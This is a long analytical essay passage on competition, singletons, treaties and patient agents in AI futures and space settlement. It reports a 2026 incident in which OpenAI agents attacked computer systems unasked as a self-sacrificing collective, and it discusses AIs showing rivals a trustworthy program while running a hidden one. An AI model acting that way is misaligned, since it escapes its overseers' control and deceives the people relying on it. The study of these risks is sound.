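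Error correction can easily meet that standard for stored data. With the rate of bit flips assumed earlier, and seven copies of each bit instead of five, the chance of any error anywhere over a billion years would be only about 1 in 20,000, even if each of the ten billion colonies stored a petabyte.

Learning is the harder problem, and Hanson's point about local adaptation applies to colonies even more than to departments. One colony might spend a million years mining comets while another studied a black hole. If their goals drifted in different directions, they would produce the variation that selection needs. A flaw shared by every copy might instead lead all the colonies to abandon paperclips for the same new goal. That would be a disaster for the paperclip maker, but it would create no variation in goals for selection to act on.

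The danger from a colony that goes wrong also depends on where it is. Deep inside settled space, it would be surrounded by loyal neighbours and have nothing unclaimed to take, so it could grow only by fighting. At the frontier, it could simply move on faster than the others. To prevent this, the singleton could launch every probe from home and build colonies that could not launch more. No colony would then have descendants to inherit a changed goal. At half the speed of light, a probe would reach the far edge of the Milky Way in about 150,000 years, but the singleton would have to launch at least 100 billion probes to reach every star, and make sure that no colony learned to build its own.

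### Forbidding expansion

A singleton could avoid all of this by having no colonies. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from leaving to settle empty parts of space.

One successful escape could defeat the policy. Suppose a ship leaves at half the speed of light for a star 20 light years away, and ten years later a faster ship follows at 60% of the speed of light. The first ship arrives after 40 years and the second after about 43, so the settlers have about three years to build something, perhaps another ship. The singleton could station guards around nearby stars in advance, but those stations would themselves be colonies.

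How much a singleton would lose by banning colonies depends on its goal. One that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would give up nearly all the paperclips it could ever make, since the Milky Way has at least 100 billion other stars. One that only wanted to protect life on Earth would lose much less, at least until the sun made the planet uninhabitable. Either singleton would remain small, while any civilisation elsewhere would be free to grow.

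### Meeting someone else

Finnveden and colleagues claim that a dominant institution could defend its position, but their main exception is aliens, since an alien civilisation might already be more powerful when the two first met. Assadi credits Finnveden with the broader point that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet, but leaves it out of the analysis to keep the subject manageable. Aliens who had never restrained competition among themselves might have become pure expanders long before the meeting, and a singleton that had given up growth for other goals could lose to them or have to spend most of its resources on an arms race.

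In 2021, Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published a model that estimates when humanity's descendants might meet aliens. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands quickly, visibly changes the space it occupies and prevents new civilisations from arising there. They argue that humanity seems to have appeared early, because if advanced life requires several very unlikely evolutionary steps, most of it should arise much later than now, on planets whose stars last for trillions of years. They explain this by supposing that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so new civilisations can only arise before then.

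The model has three parameters: the number of unlikely steps, how often grabby civilisations arise, and how fast they expand. The researchers infer that the speed is high because nobody has seen a grabby civilisation. One that expands at a large fraction of the speed of light arrives soon after the light that would reveal it, so there is little time to see it coming. The researchers estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. On these estimates, humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

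A grabby civilisation need not be a pure expander, because the model describes how civilisations spread but not what they want. A paperclip maker, for example, would also want millions of galaxies.

A singleton may also never meet another civilisation. The simplest explanation for an empty sky is that life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely large, so the nearest aliens are too far away ever to reach us. The grabby model's estimates depend on a longer and less secure argument. Part of that argument treats humanity's early appearance as something that needs explaining, as if humans were a random draw from all the civilisations that will ever exist. Philosophers disagree about whether that kind of reasoning is sound, and without it there is much less reason to expect to meet aliens.

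Even if the aliens expanded faster, they might not take everything. Suppose a singleton and an alien civilisation start expanding at the same time, a billion light years apart, and the singleton spreads at 79% of the aliens' speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, their frontiers would meet 44% of the way from the singleton's home to the aliens'. Whether the singleton could then hold its border would depend on how much easier it is to defend territory in space than to seize it. A singleton that had forbidden expansion would face the same aliens with only one star's resources.

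## Can many powers restrain competition without a single ruler?

Without a ruler, rivals can still end a race that hurts all of them, but only if they make a deal that each can trust the others to keep.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse when they ask whether good values can survive competition. In the first, competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both accept a deal to keep their arsenals small, because both would rather spend the money on something else. In the second, one party wants the race itself. A party that only wants to expand, which Carlsmith calls "locust-like", has nothing to gain from slowing down.

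Suppose two civilisations, one making paperclips and the other staples, can settle 100 stars. If both travel slowly, each gets 50. If both race, each gets 30, because each burns 20 stars' worth of resources to go faster. If only one races, it burns 20, keeps 70 and leaves 10 for the other. Each civilisation therefore gets 20 more stars by racing, whatever the other does. But if both agreed to travel slowly and kept the agreement, each would get 50 stars instead of 30.

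A pure expander, unlike the staple maker, values a star burned for speed as much as a star kept. If it and the paperclip maker both race, the expander scores 50 (30 kept and 20 burned), the same as if both went slowly. If it races alone, it scores 90. The paperclip maker therefore can't offer it a better deal by proposing that both slow down. It has to use force, either to stop the expander or to make sure that nobody creates one.

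Carlsmith admits that his example is slightly unfair, because his agent wants exactly what others would like it to stop doing. Many pure expanders would be easier to deal with. One that wanted to own as many stars as possible would dislike burning them and might happily agree to a border. But it would not accept a permanent limit on its growth, and a coordinated order needs such limits to stop selection.

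### Why rational rivals still fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 60%, and each side would lose 10 from fighting, whoever won. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would.

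In general, if V is the value of the prize, p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war, then a deal that gives A a share x is at least as good as war for both when

pV − c_A ≤ x ≤ pV + c_B

The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, or 20 in the example, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If A enjoyed fighting, c_A would be negative. At c_A = −15, A would demand at least 75, B would concede at most 70, and no deal would be possible.

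Some prizes are hard to divide, such as the throne of Spain in Fearon's example. Assadi points out that the two sides could settle even this dispute with a lottery weighted by their chances of winning a war. According to Fearon, only two obstacles can really explain why rational states fail to reach a deal.

One cause of war is private information. Suppose A may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%. With the weapon, A would refuse anything below 70. B could offer 70, keep 30 and be sure of peace. If B offers 50 instead, it keeps 50 if A has no weapon, but if A has one, they fight a war that is worth only 10 to B. If B thinks there is a 25% chance that the weapon exists, the low offer is worth 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40. That is more than 30, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 25% chance of war. A could prevent the war by showing B the weapon, but this might teach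 B how to defeat it. Merely claiming to have the weapon wouldn't convince B, because A would say the same if it were bluffing.

The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose there is no secret weapon, and A and B agree to split the prize 60 to 40. If the new territory gives A an 80% chance of winning the next war, A can demand a new deal that leaves B with between 10 and 30. B can expect 30 from fighting now, so it has reason to fight before A gets stronger, even if A sincerely promises to be satisfied with 60. Courts solve this problem within a country by enforcing contracts, but no court can force a great power to keep a treaty.

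Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way. This can happen, for instance, when two sides are negotiating over land that would make its owner stronger, as with the Golan Heights in 1967. Fast economic growth would make the problem worse. If the number of robots in one country doubled every month and the number in its neighbour doubled every year, the first country's advantage would grow about 2,000-fold in the year after they signed a treaty.

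Sometimes one side concludes that no deal with the other is worth having. In the Second World War, the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, largely because they did not believe they could enforce a deal with Hitler, according to Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining*. A pure expander that treated every truce as a chance to grow would put its neighbours in much the same position. But Fearon notes that long wars often end in a negotiated settlement, so people may be too quick to decide that only victory is acceptable.

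### Proof, deposits and treaty machines

Technology might weaken both obstacles. Assadi suggests that rivals could use zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the United States wants other countries to believe that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack and strike back. The most convincing evidence, such as where its submarines are, would help an enemy destroy those forces. A proof could reveal only the conclusion, although someone would still have to check that the data behind it described real submarines. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could show how determined a leader was to fight.

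For the commitment problem, Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if they break the rules. In the race for 100 stars, racing brings either civilisation 20 extra stars, so a deposit worth more than 20 would make it better to go slowly if inspectors caught every cheat. If they caught only one in four, the deposit would have to be worth more than 80 stars, but neither civilisation expects to own more than 50 if it keeps the deal.

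Somebody also has to hold the deposit. Cryptographic escrow services can hold money without a government, though at present they mostly serve criminals, such as ransomware gangs. But they can't hold stars, and money might matter little to a civilisation that was about to own most of them.

Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. Once running, a treaty bot would stop either side from cheating, even if a later government wanted to. But each side would have to trust a machine that its rival had helped design.

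The Underhanded C Contest shows how risky that could be. Its entrants write C programs that look harmless to expert judges but secretly misbehave. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a disarmament scenario. Inspectors check that an object is a nuclear weapon by measuring it and comparing it with a reference object. To protect military secrets, a program reports only "yes" or "no". The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

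According to Assadi, Lennart Heim observed that this trick might not have worked in a language that lets people prove mathematically what a program does. Heim adds that the two sides could still misinterpret a program they had written together. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but a clever cheat could hide a loophole in the specification.

### Agreements that worked

The ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed in 1968 that only a state could stop people from ruining a shared resource, either by managing it or by enforcing property rights. Elinor Ostrom later found many communities that protected their shared resources without a state. Assadi mentions farmers in Switzerland and Japan whose rules for common land have lasted for centuries, and the fishers of Alanya, who shared out their fishing spots with no outside enforcer.

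Alanya's scheme was unusually easy to enforce. The fishers moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places and had a reason to keep the rota going. Anyone who cheated had to fish in plain view on a spot assigned to someone else, who would be the first to notice. A fisher who got away with it caught some extra fish but didn't become strong enough to take over the bay.

Assadi's international example is the campaign against CFCs, chemicals once common in fridges and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Fairly few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could switch to substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. When emissions of one banned CFC rose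 again after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

An agreement to limit growth would have few of these advantages. Substitutes for CFCs let countries keep their fridges, but nothing would replace the power a country would have gained by growing. A data centre is also easier to hide than a gas that spreads around the world. Above all, the gains from cheating compound, so a country that grows in secret may eventually be too strong for anyone to punish.

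Greater wealth might make agreement easier. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that richer people have more to steal but care less about each extra dollar, and that the second effect is stronger. Suppose two equally rich people could fight, with the winner taking everything and the loser keeping only a bare living. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, someone with a 60% chance of winning would fight if each started with twice a bare living, but not if each started with ten times as much as a bare living. But this argument relies on human psychology. A paperclip maker doesn't lose interest in paperclips as it makes more, so wealth wouldn't make it more peaceful.

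### AIs that show each other their code

Some writers expect advanced AIs to be far better at making deals than humans. Assadi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even if people try to play them against each other. On this view, an AI could rewrite its own code so that it had to keep a promise, then show the others that code as proof.

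For example, each side could run a simple program that reads the other side's program, goes slowly if the two are identical, and races if they aren't. If the paperclip maker and the staple maker both run it, they both go slowly and get 50 stars each. If the staple maker edits its program so that it always races, the programs no longer match, so the paperclip maker races too and they get only 30 each. Cheating now leaves the staple maker worse off, and nobody else has to enforce the agreement.

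This rule is fragile because a single extra space would make the programs differ. A more tolerant program could try to prove that the other side would keep the deal, however its code was written. Either way, each AI has to understand the other's code and know that this code really controls the other side's ships.

If future AIs resemble today's, their code could be very hard to understand. Assadi notes that such an AI might find its own code about as hard to read, and to modify at will, as humans find their brains. AIs might redesign themselves to be more transparent so that others would trust them more. But a rival would still have to check for hidden tricks like the one that won the 2015 contest, and an AI could show its rivals a trustworthy program while using a different one to control its ships.

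AIs may also cooperate without reading one another's code. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei says they behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. But all of them came from one company, so the incident is more relevant to Shulman's superorganisms than to whether rivals with different goals could keep a treaty.

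### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

The leading AI companies ran into both of Fearon's obstacles when they discussed slowing down together. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan in which independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators address the problem of private information because they could check whether a company was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did.

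The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to any company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies did not need to wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

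The lawsuit bears directly on the commitment problem. Companies can usually rely on one another's promises because courts enforce contracts, but a court might punish them for making this promise. The plaintiffs also point out that a deal can benefit everyone in a race at the expense of their customers, a possibility that the race for stars leaves out.

Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Anthropic setting the pace of a race it is winning. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Even a sincere leading company would benefit from a limit that kept every company in its current position, so its support for such a limit is weak evidence about its motives.

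On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits may help companies learn what their rivals are doing, but the accord doesn't stop any of them from leaving.

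In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for laws that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Amodei rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, even if it also encourages them to be safer. Both describe the dilemma of the two civilisations. A company that slows down alone falls behind, but if it keeps going, it gives the others a reason to keep going too.

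### When does a coordinated order become a singleton?

The members of a coordinated order have to decide what to do when one of them leaves. Suppose ten equally powerful members agree to double their resources no more than once a year, then one leaves and starts doubling every month. It will match the other nine combined in about three and a half months. If it instead grew by 101% a year while they grew by 100%, matching them would take about 440 years.

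If defence is much easier than attack, the other nine can let it leave, although they may lose the race for unclaimed resources. They might also discourage it from leaving by refusing to trade with it if it does, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders. Otherwise, they must stop it before it becomes too strong.

An order that could reliably stop any member, even the strongest, from breaking away would be close to a singleton. But Bostrom's singleton also controls things like taxes and territory, whereas the members of a treaty could jointly enforce the growth limit without anyone having authority over anything else. This difference is small, because a limit on growth already helps determine who ends up with which territory.

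Assadi finds a similar borderline case in American history. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state roughly as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. By this definition, it is unclear whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. The confederation could not collect taxes directly, and its members soon replaced it with a stronger federal government. When eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the others brought them back by force. This is only one example, but it shows how an agreement among equals can become much more like a single ruler.

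A coordinated order can still differ from a dictatorship in who makes the decisions. If seven of ten members must agree to authorise force, no single member can use the order's power for its own goals. Bostrom would count some such orders as singletons, since a singleton can be democratic. Whether or not we call the order a singleton, the practical question is how it controls its own power.

### The price of enforcement

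To stop pure expanders from winning, someone has to notice them while they are still weak. Suppose one upload secretly starts copying itself and the number of copies doubles every day. After 30 days there are about a billion, so yearly inspections of every computer would be far too late. A singleton could do all the watching itself, but in a coordinated order each member would have to watch its own people and let other members check that it was doing so. Coordination might therefore require more surveillance than a singleton would.

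The rules would also restrict choices that many people think others have no right to control. Carlsmith mentions limits on reproduction, space settlement, technological progress and military power, as well as bans on creating agents with certain values. He compares this to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A family that wanted to settle another star might have to convince officials that its descendants would not become pure expanders in 10,000 years.

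Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that the rulers of a totalitarian world government would have no outside world where they could see a better way of life. Such a government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its rulers would find it easier to prevent all change than to work out which changes threatened them.

Several independent member governments would give people some protection. People could flee a bad government for a better one, and governments could copy each other's successes. But the governments could also agree to send refugees back, and escaping a group of cooperating tyrants might be no easier than escaping a single tyrant. A singleton could provide some of the same benefits. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, but a bad one would have little reason to do this.

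Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require much restraint on competition, at least where pure expanders are concerned. He worries that people compare unrestrained competition with their favourite version of a controlled world, which may not be the version they get. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-run order is worth 100, a tyranny −50 and unrestrained competition 10. Trying to create the order is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting it, rather than a tyranny, is above 40%.

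That threshold depends on how bad a world of pure expanders would be. Carlsmith points out that the expanders would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. If their world were worth 40 instead of 10, the order would need more than a 60% chance of turning out well. Carlsmith still thinks we should not simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could quite plausibly be terrible.

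Assadi raises a different doubt, about whether deliberate efforts could make much difference. Someone who worries about competition because they think people have little control over history should also doubt their own ability to change its course. This is a good reason for modesty, but it doesn't show that trying is useless. Stone Age foragers couldn't coordinate across continents, but modern governments have done so, for example by agreeing to limit CFCs. Assadi tentatively suggests that encouraging cooperation among many powers may be more promising than encouraging a world government.

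Optimistic accelerationists can object that slowing technology down costs lives. Amodei takes this objection seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he thinks even an extra year or two to study AI models before they become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risks. The objection is much stronger against a permanent limit on technology, which could prevent some diseases from ever becoming curable.

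Land's argument leads to a further objection, that an alliance is itself a competitor. Like the country that taxed outsourcing, it would fall behind any neighbour that ignored its rules, even if pure expanders had no other advantages. This is a serious problem for an alliance that leaves out a major power, but one that included everybody able to compete could be slow without being overtaken. Its members would have to form it while they were still fairly equal, because once one had pulled far ahead, the others would have little to offer it and no way to threaten it.

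## Can agents with other goals keep pace with pure expanders?

A paperclip maker that is willing to wait might not need a singleton or a treaty to protect its goal. In the growth example, group B ended up with 1/22,000 as much as its rival because it spent a third of its surplus on paperclips from the start. If it had reinvested everything, the two groups would have stayed equal for the full 1,000 years. B could then have turned half of the world's resources into paperclips, making far more of them than it did by starting early.

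This plan suits any agent that cares about the distant future and doesn't mind waiting. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, at whatever date, can postpone making them. The hobbyists in Bostrom's scenario presumably want to enjoy leisure throughout their lives, so they can't put it all off. The plan also requires the competition for growth to end eventually, because if the paperclip maker starts using its resources to make paperclips while its rivals are still growing, it falls behind from then on.

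### What it costs to carry a goal

In 2012, Carl Shulman estimated how much this plan would slow an agent down in a race to settle space. Assadi knows of no earlier version of the argument. Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. In Hanson's model of such a race, colonists who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind. Shulman's Eudaimonians instead travel at close to top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start making people happy.

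In the meantime, their probes have to carry the instruction to do so. Both civilisations would use self-replicating probes, which land near a star, build factories and launch more probes. Each probe would need an AI to run the operation, maps of the sky and a huge technical library, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman reckons that instructions about what to do at the end might add one part in a billion to that. They could be as short as an order to obey later messages travelling behind the frontier.

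Data storage would also be a small part of the probe. Engines, fuel, manufacturing equipment and protection against collisions could weigh thousands of times more. Shulman therefore guesses that carrying the goal might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, or about four days' travel at nearly the speed of light. Differences in the spacing of stars and occasional supernovae would matter much more.

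The expansion of the universe ends the race before the four-day handicap can grow large enough to matter. Distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so only those within a few billion light years can be reached. In an endless race, even this tiny handicap would be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead, and could go around the Eudaimonians and enclose them.

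### How many stars is a little speed worth?

The Locusts could also gain speed by wasting resources. They might take whole solar systems apart to build many-stage rockets, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations could help the frontier move very slightly faster. Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would do the same as long as they gained more than they used up. As the universe filled up, extra speed would win them fewer new places, so they would cut back. They would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached, because no unclaimed places would remain.

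This leaves a gap between the two strategies. Suppose that burning one star wins k stars that the other side would otherwise have reached first. The Eudaimonians burn a star only if k is more than 1, but the Locusts burn it if k is more than 0. If each side would otherwise get 50 stars and k is 0.1, the Locusts can burn everything they have and take only five or six stars from the Eudaimonians. If k is 0.9, they can take 45, burn those too, and take the rest of the Eudaimonians' stars.

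So Shulman's conclusion holds only if k falls quickly from above 1 to nearly 0. There is some reason to expect this, because the fuel a rocket needs rises exponentially with the speed it gains, and nothing can go faster than light. Carlsmith worries about an expander that would burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster, but says he is no expert on the physics. Nobody has built the kind of rocket such an expander would use, so k is still largely a guess.

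In his reply to Shulman, Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the resources left unburned, if it competed as hard as everyone else and used its stars only once they were too far behind the frontier to help it compete. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

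### Does selection favour patience?

The same reasoning applies to competition on Earth. In *Why might the future be good?*, AI safety researcher Christiano (2013) argues that evolution doesn't favour selfishness as such. He imagines an altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist would be foolish to start making people happy while the rival spread unchecked, so he would gather resources just as eagerly as the rival, or join with others to stop him.

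Animals and organisations that spread for the sake of spreading have done very well, which seems to be evidence that agents with other goals can't keep pace. Christiano's explanation is that animals don't work backwards from distant outcomes, so they spread only if they have immediate urges that make them spread. Organisations that value growth for its own sake also find it easier to grow than those that must keep reminding themselves what the growth is for. Humans are also bad at passing on their values. A charitable foundation has to hire from the same pool of people as everyone else, and over the years its values drift back towards the values of that pool. An AI that planned well and copied itself exactly would have neither problem.

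Christiano thinks selection favours patience. If two equally rich investors earn 5% a year, and one spends 4% of his wealth each year while the other spends 1%, the patient one will be about 20 times as rich as the other after a century. On this view, the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. He expects them to be fairly altruistic, because people's selfish wishes mostly concern their own near future.

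But a pure expander is as patient as an agent can be, and so is a religious fanatic with a thousand-year plan. Selection for patience would remove impatient goals and leave the patient ones with roughly the shares they started with. This helps altruists only if there are many of them at the start.

Hanson is less hopeful in *On Evolved Values*. He says that people who use their current resources to pursue their current values must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. This is true of people who put other things ahead of reproduction, but not of someone who reproduces as fast as anybody else in order to serve other values later. Hanson and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about how many agents would do that.

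Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, grants that altruism might survive this way but doubts that it would be more than a minority value. Much of today's kindness comes from emotions that competition could still eliminate, even if a few strategic altruists kept up. Tomasik also doubts that caring about the very distant future gives anyone much of an advantage. Companies and rich people have great influence over governments, and it is hard to see how thinking a million years ahead would help to displace them. If AI is the key to the future, rich egoists can invest in it too. And an egoist who expected to live for billions of years would have as much reason as any altruist to plan that far ahead.

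Tomasik distrusts clever theoretical arguments for dramatic change, and guesses that the balance of egoism and altruism in the far future will roughly resemble the balance among powerful people today. That is a reasonable starting point for the next century, but less reasonable for a world of AIs that can copy themselves exactly, since almost nothing about today's elites depends on exact copying.

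### The strategy-stealing assumption

In 2019, Christiano stated the idea more precisely and named it the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning useful for many different goals, as energy and computing power are.

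The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

In Christiano's version, how much each side holds matters. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI controls 1%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and have every group copy what the AI does. On average, they would keep their 99%. They could do better by joining forces to shut the AI down.

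This is an assumption, whereas the result about noughts and crosses is a theorem. It also requires humans to have AIs that work on their behalf and are as capable as their rival, so Christiano regards it as a reason to solve the problem of controlling AI. Some strategies might be too subtle for any human to follow, and an AI that took only steps its owner understood could not copy them. Christiano replies that the owner needn't understand each step, and can ask for something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it". That seems right as long as the owner can tell whether he is still in control.

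Humans might also squander their share. Some will spend everything now, and others may, through poor judgment, give their money to an AI with strange goals.

### Where copying fails

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith listed ways good values might have a disadvantage that copying could not remove.

| Disadvantage | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Burning resources for speed | An expander burns a galaxy to travel 1% faster | Physics: how much speed the fuel buys |
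| Moral constraints | One side refuses to lie, cheat or steal | The goal |
| Harm done by the winning strategy | The most productive workers are miserable | Technology decides what wins, and the goal decides whether misery is a cost |
| Fragile dependants | One side has to protect biological humans | The goal requires it, and physics sets the price |
| Indifference to value drift | A rival doesn't check what its successors want | The rival's goal, and how hard checking is |
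| Unequal persuasion | One set of values is easier to spread | The audience |
| Lack of caution | A rival launches its probes before thinking | Temperament, and how much physics rewards an early start |

The paperclip maker avoids several of these problems. It will lie if lying helps, it doesn't mind if its workers are miserable, and paperclips don't need air. Someone who wants humans to flourish has all of these problems. Waiting and copying therefore work better for paperclips than for most things people care about, so the usual practice of treating paperclips as a stand-in for any goal is misleading here.

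Carlsmith points out that the hope that free societies are also the most competitive rests on about a century of evidence, and that nobody has tried most of the possible ways to organise a society. If tyranny turned out to work better with AI workers, a paperclip maker could adopt it at once, but people who care about human freedom could adopt it only by giving up that freedom, at least for a while.

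The price of caution depends heavily on where the rivals start. Take two civilisations that begin a distance D apart and expand at the same speed without fighting. If one of them delays, and its rival's frontier covers a distance d in the meantime, the late starter's share of distant space is

(1 − d/D) / 2

as long as d is less than D. With no delay, each gets half. If they are 10 light years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light, a civilisation that spends five years thinking before it sets out gets a quarter, and one that spends ten years thinking gets almost nothing. Rivals on the same planet have a D of practically zero, so even a short delay could lose nearly everything. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this problem because they leave at about the same time as the Locusts.

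Carlsmith admits that he can easily find a rival with an advantage because he is free to choose the rival. Some possible goal would almost certainly do better than human values in a fight. But the real world may never produce the worst rival he can imagine, and the rivals it does produce may have handicaps of their own, such as an agent that wants to make staples but also refuses to lie.

### When is it safe to start spending?

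An agent that postpones making paperclips must eventually be able to stop expanding without losing what it has. A defensive advantage makes this possible. Suppose a rival can attack with A stars' worth of resources and must use r stars' worth to overcome one star's worth of defence. The paperclip maker then needs A/r stars' worth of defence to be safe. If the rival has 50 stars and r is 10, a paperclip maker with 50 stars needs 5 for defence and can turn the other 45 into paperclips. If r is 1, it needs all 50 for defence.

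The rival must also have stopped growing. Suppose a paperclip maker stops growing when the two are equal, but the rival keeps growing by 3% a year. Even if r is 100, the paperclip maker will need everything it has for defence after about 150 years. This is why Shulman has the Eudaimonians wait until nothing is left to claim. After that, A can't rise much except by conquest.

Assadi describes the same plan more generally and suggests that the foragers of the Andaman Islands, who were out of reach of farmers' ships, may be a precedent for the safe stage. Some of them still live by foraging. However, the islanders hadn't won a contest first, and their safety ended when other people learned to navigate the ocean.

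The expansion of the universe could eventually protect an agent from distant rivals in a way that no new technology could undo. In tens of billions of years, several times the present age of the Earth, it will have carried groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can ever travel from one group to another. An agent that controlled a whole group would then be safe from agents in other groups, though it would still have to deal with any rivals inside its own.

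Assadi doubts that anyone can yet tell whether technology will ultimately favour defence. People might also be unwilling to give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future. A machine could wait more easily, but only if people had built it to.

There are good arguments on both sides about whether defenders would win a war in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that they would, because an attacker has to carry everything across enormous distances while the defender is already there. The commenter therefore estimates that leaving pure expanders alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value. But the most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge, and a defender who had to build smaller ones for safety would produce less. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence would win.

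Some weapons might destroy territory without capturing it. An attacker might be able to make stars explode or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The same commenter puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could cause vacuum decay at roughly 40%. A pure expander would gain no territory by causing it. However, if anyone with a small laboratory could cause it, someone would have to police every laboratory in reach, and the agents would again need a singleton or a treaty.

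### Would competition go on shaping goals anyway?

A patient agent must also keep the same goal while it waits. For this reason, some people who think about AI expect an agent's values to keep affecting how well it competes. They accept that a pleasure-loving agent could copy the habits of a hard-working one and enjoy itself later, but this only helps if its future self and successors still share its goal, and ensuring that takes effort. An agent that is happy for any powerful successor to take over doesn't need to make that effort.

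The problem arises when an agent builds a new AI or does anything else that might change the agent itself. A devout person may avoid books that could weaken his faith, and so learn less than his neighbours. A country may hesitate to found colonies that could break away. Britain lost its American colonies, but its language and many of its laws spread across a continent because it had founded them.

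Copying less carefully can help a lineage spread its goals, but only up to a point, because a lineage that changes completely in every generation preserves nothing. Suppose two lineages start at the same size. The careful one doubles each round, and every copy is faithful. The careless one saves time on checking and multiplies by 2.2, but 5% of its new copies want something else. Its faithful members still multiply by 2.09 each round, and after 50 rounds they outnumber the careful lineage about nine to one. If 15% of copies went wrong, the faithful members would multiply by only 1.87 and fall behind, so selection in this example favours an intermediate amount of care.

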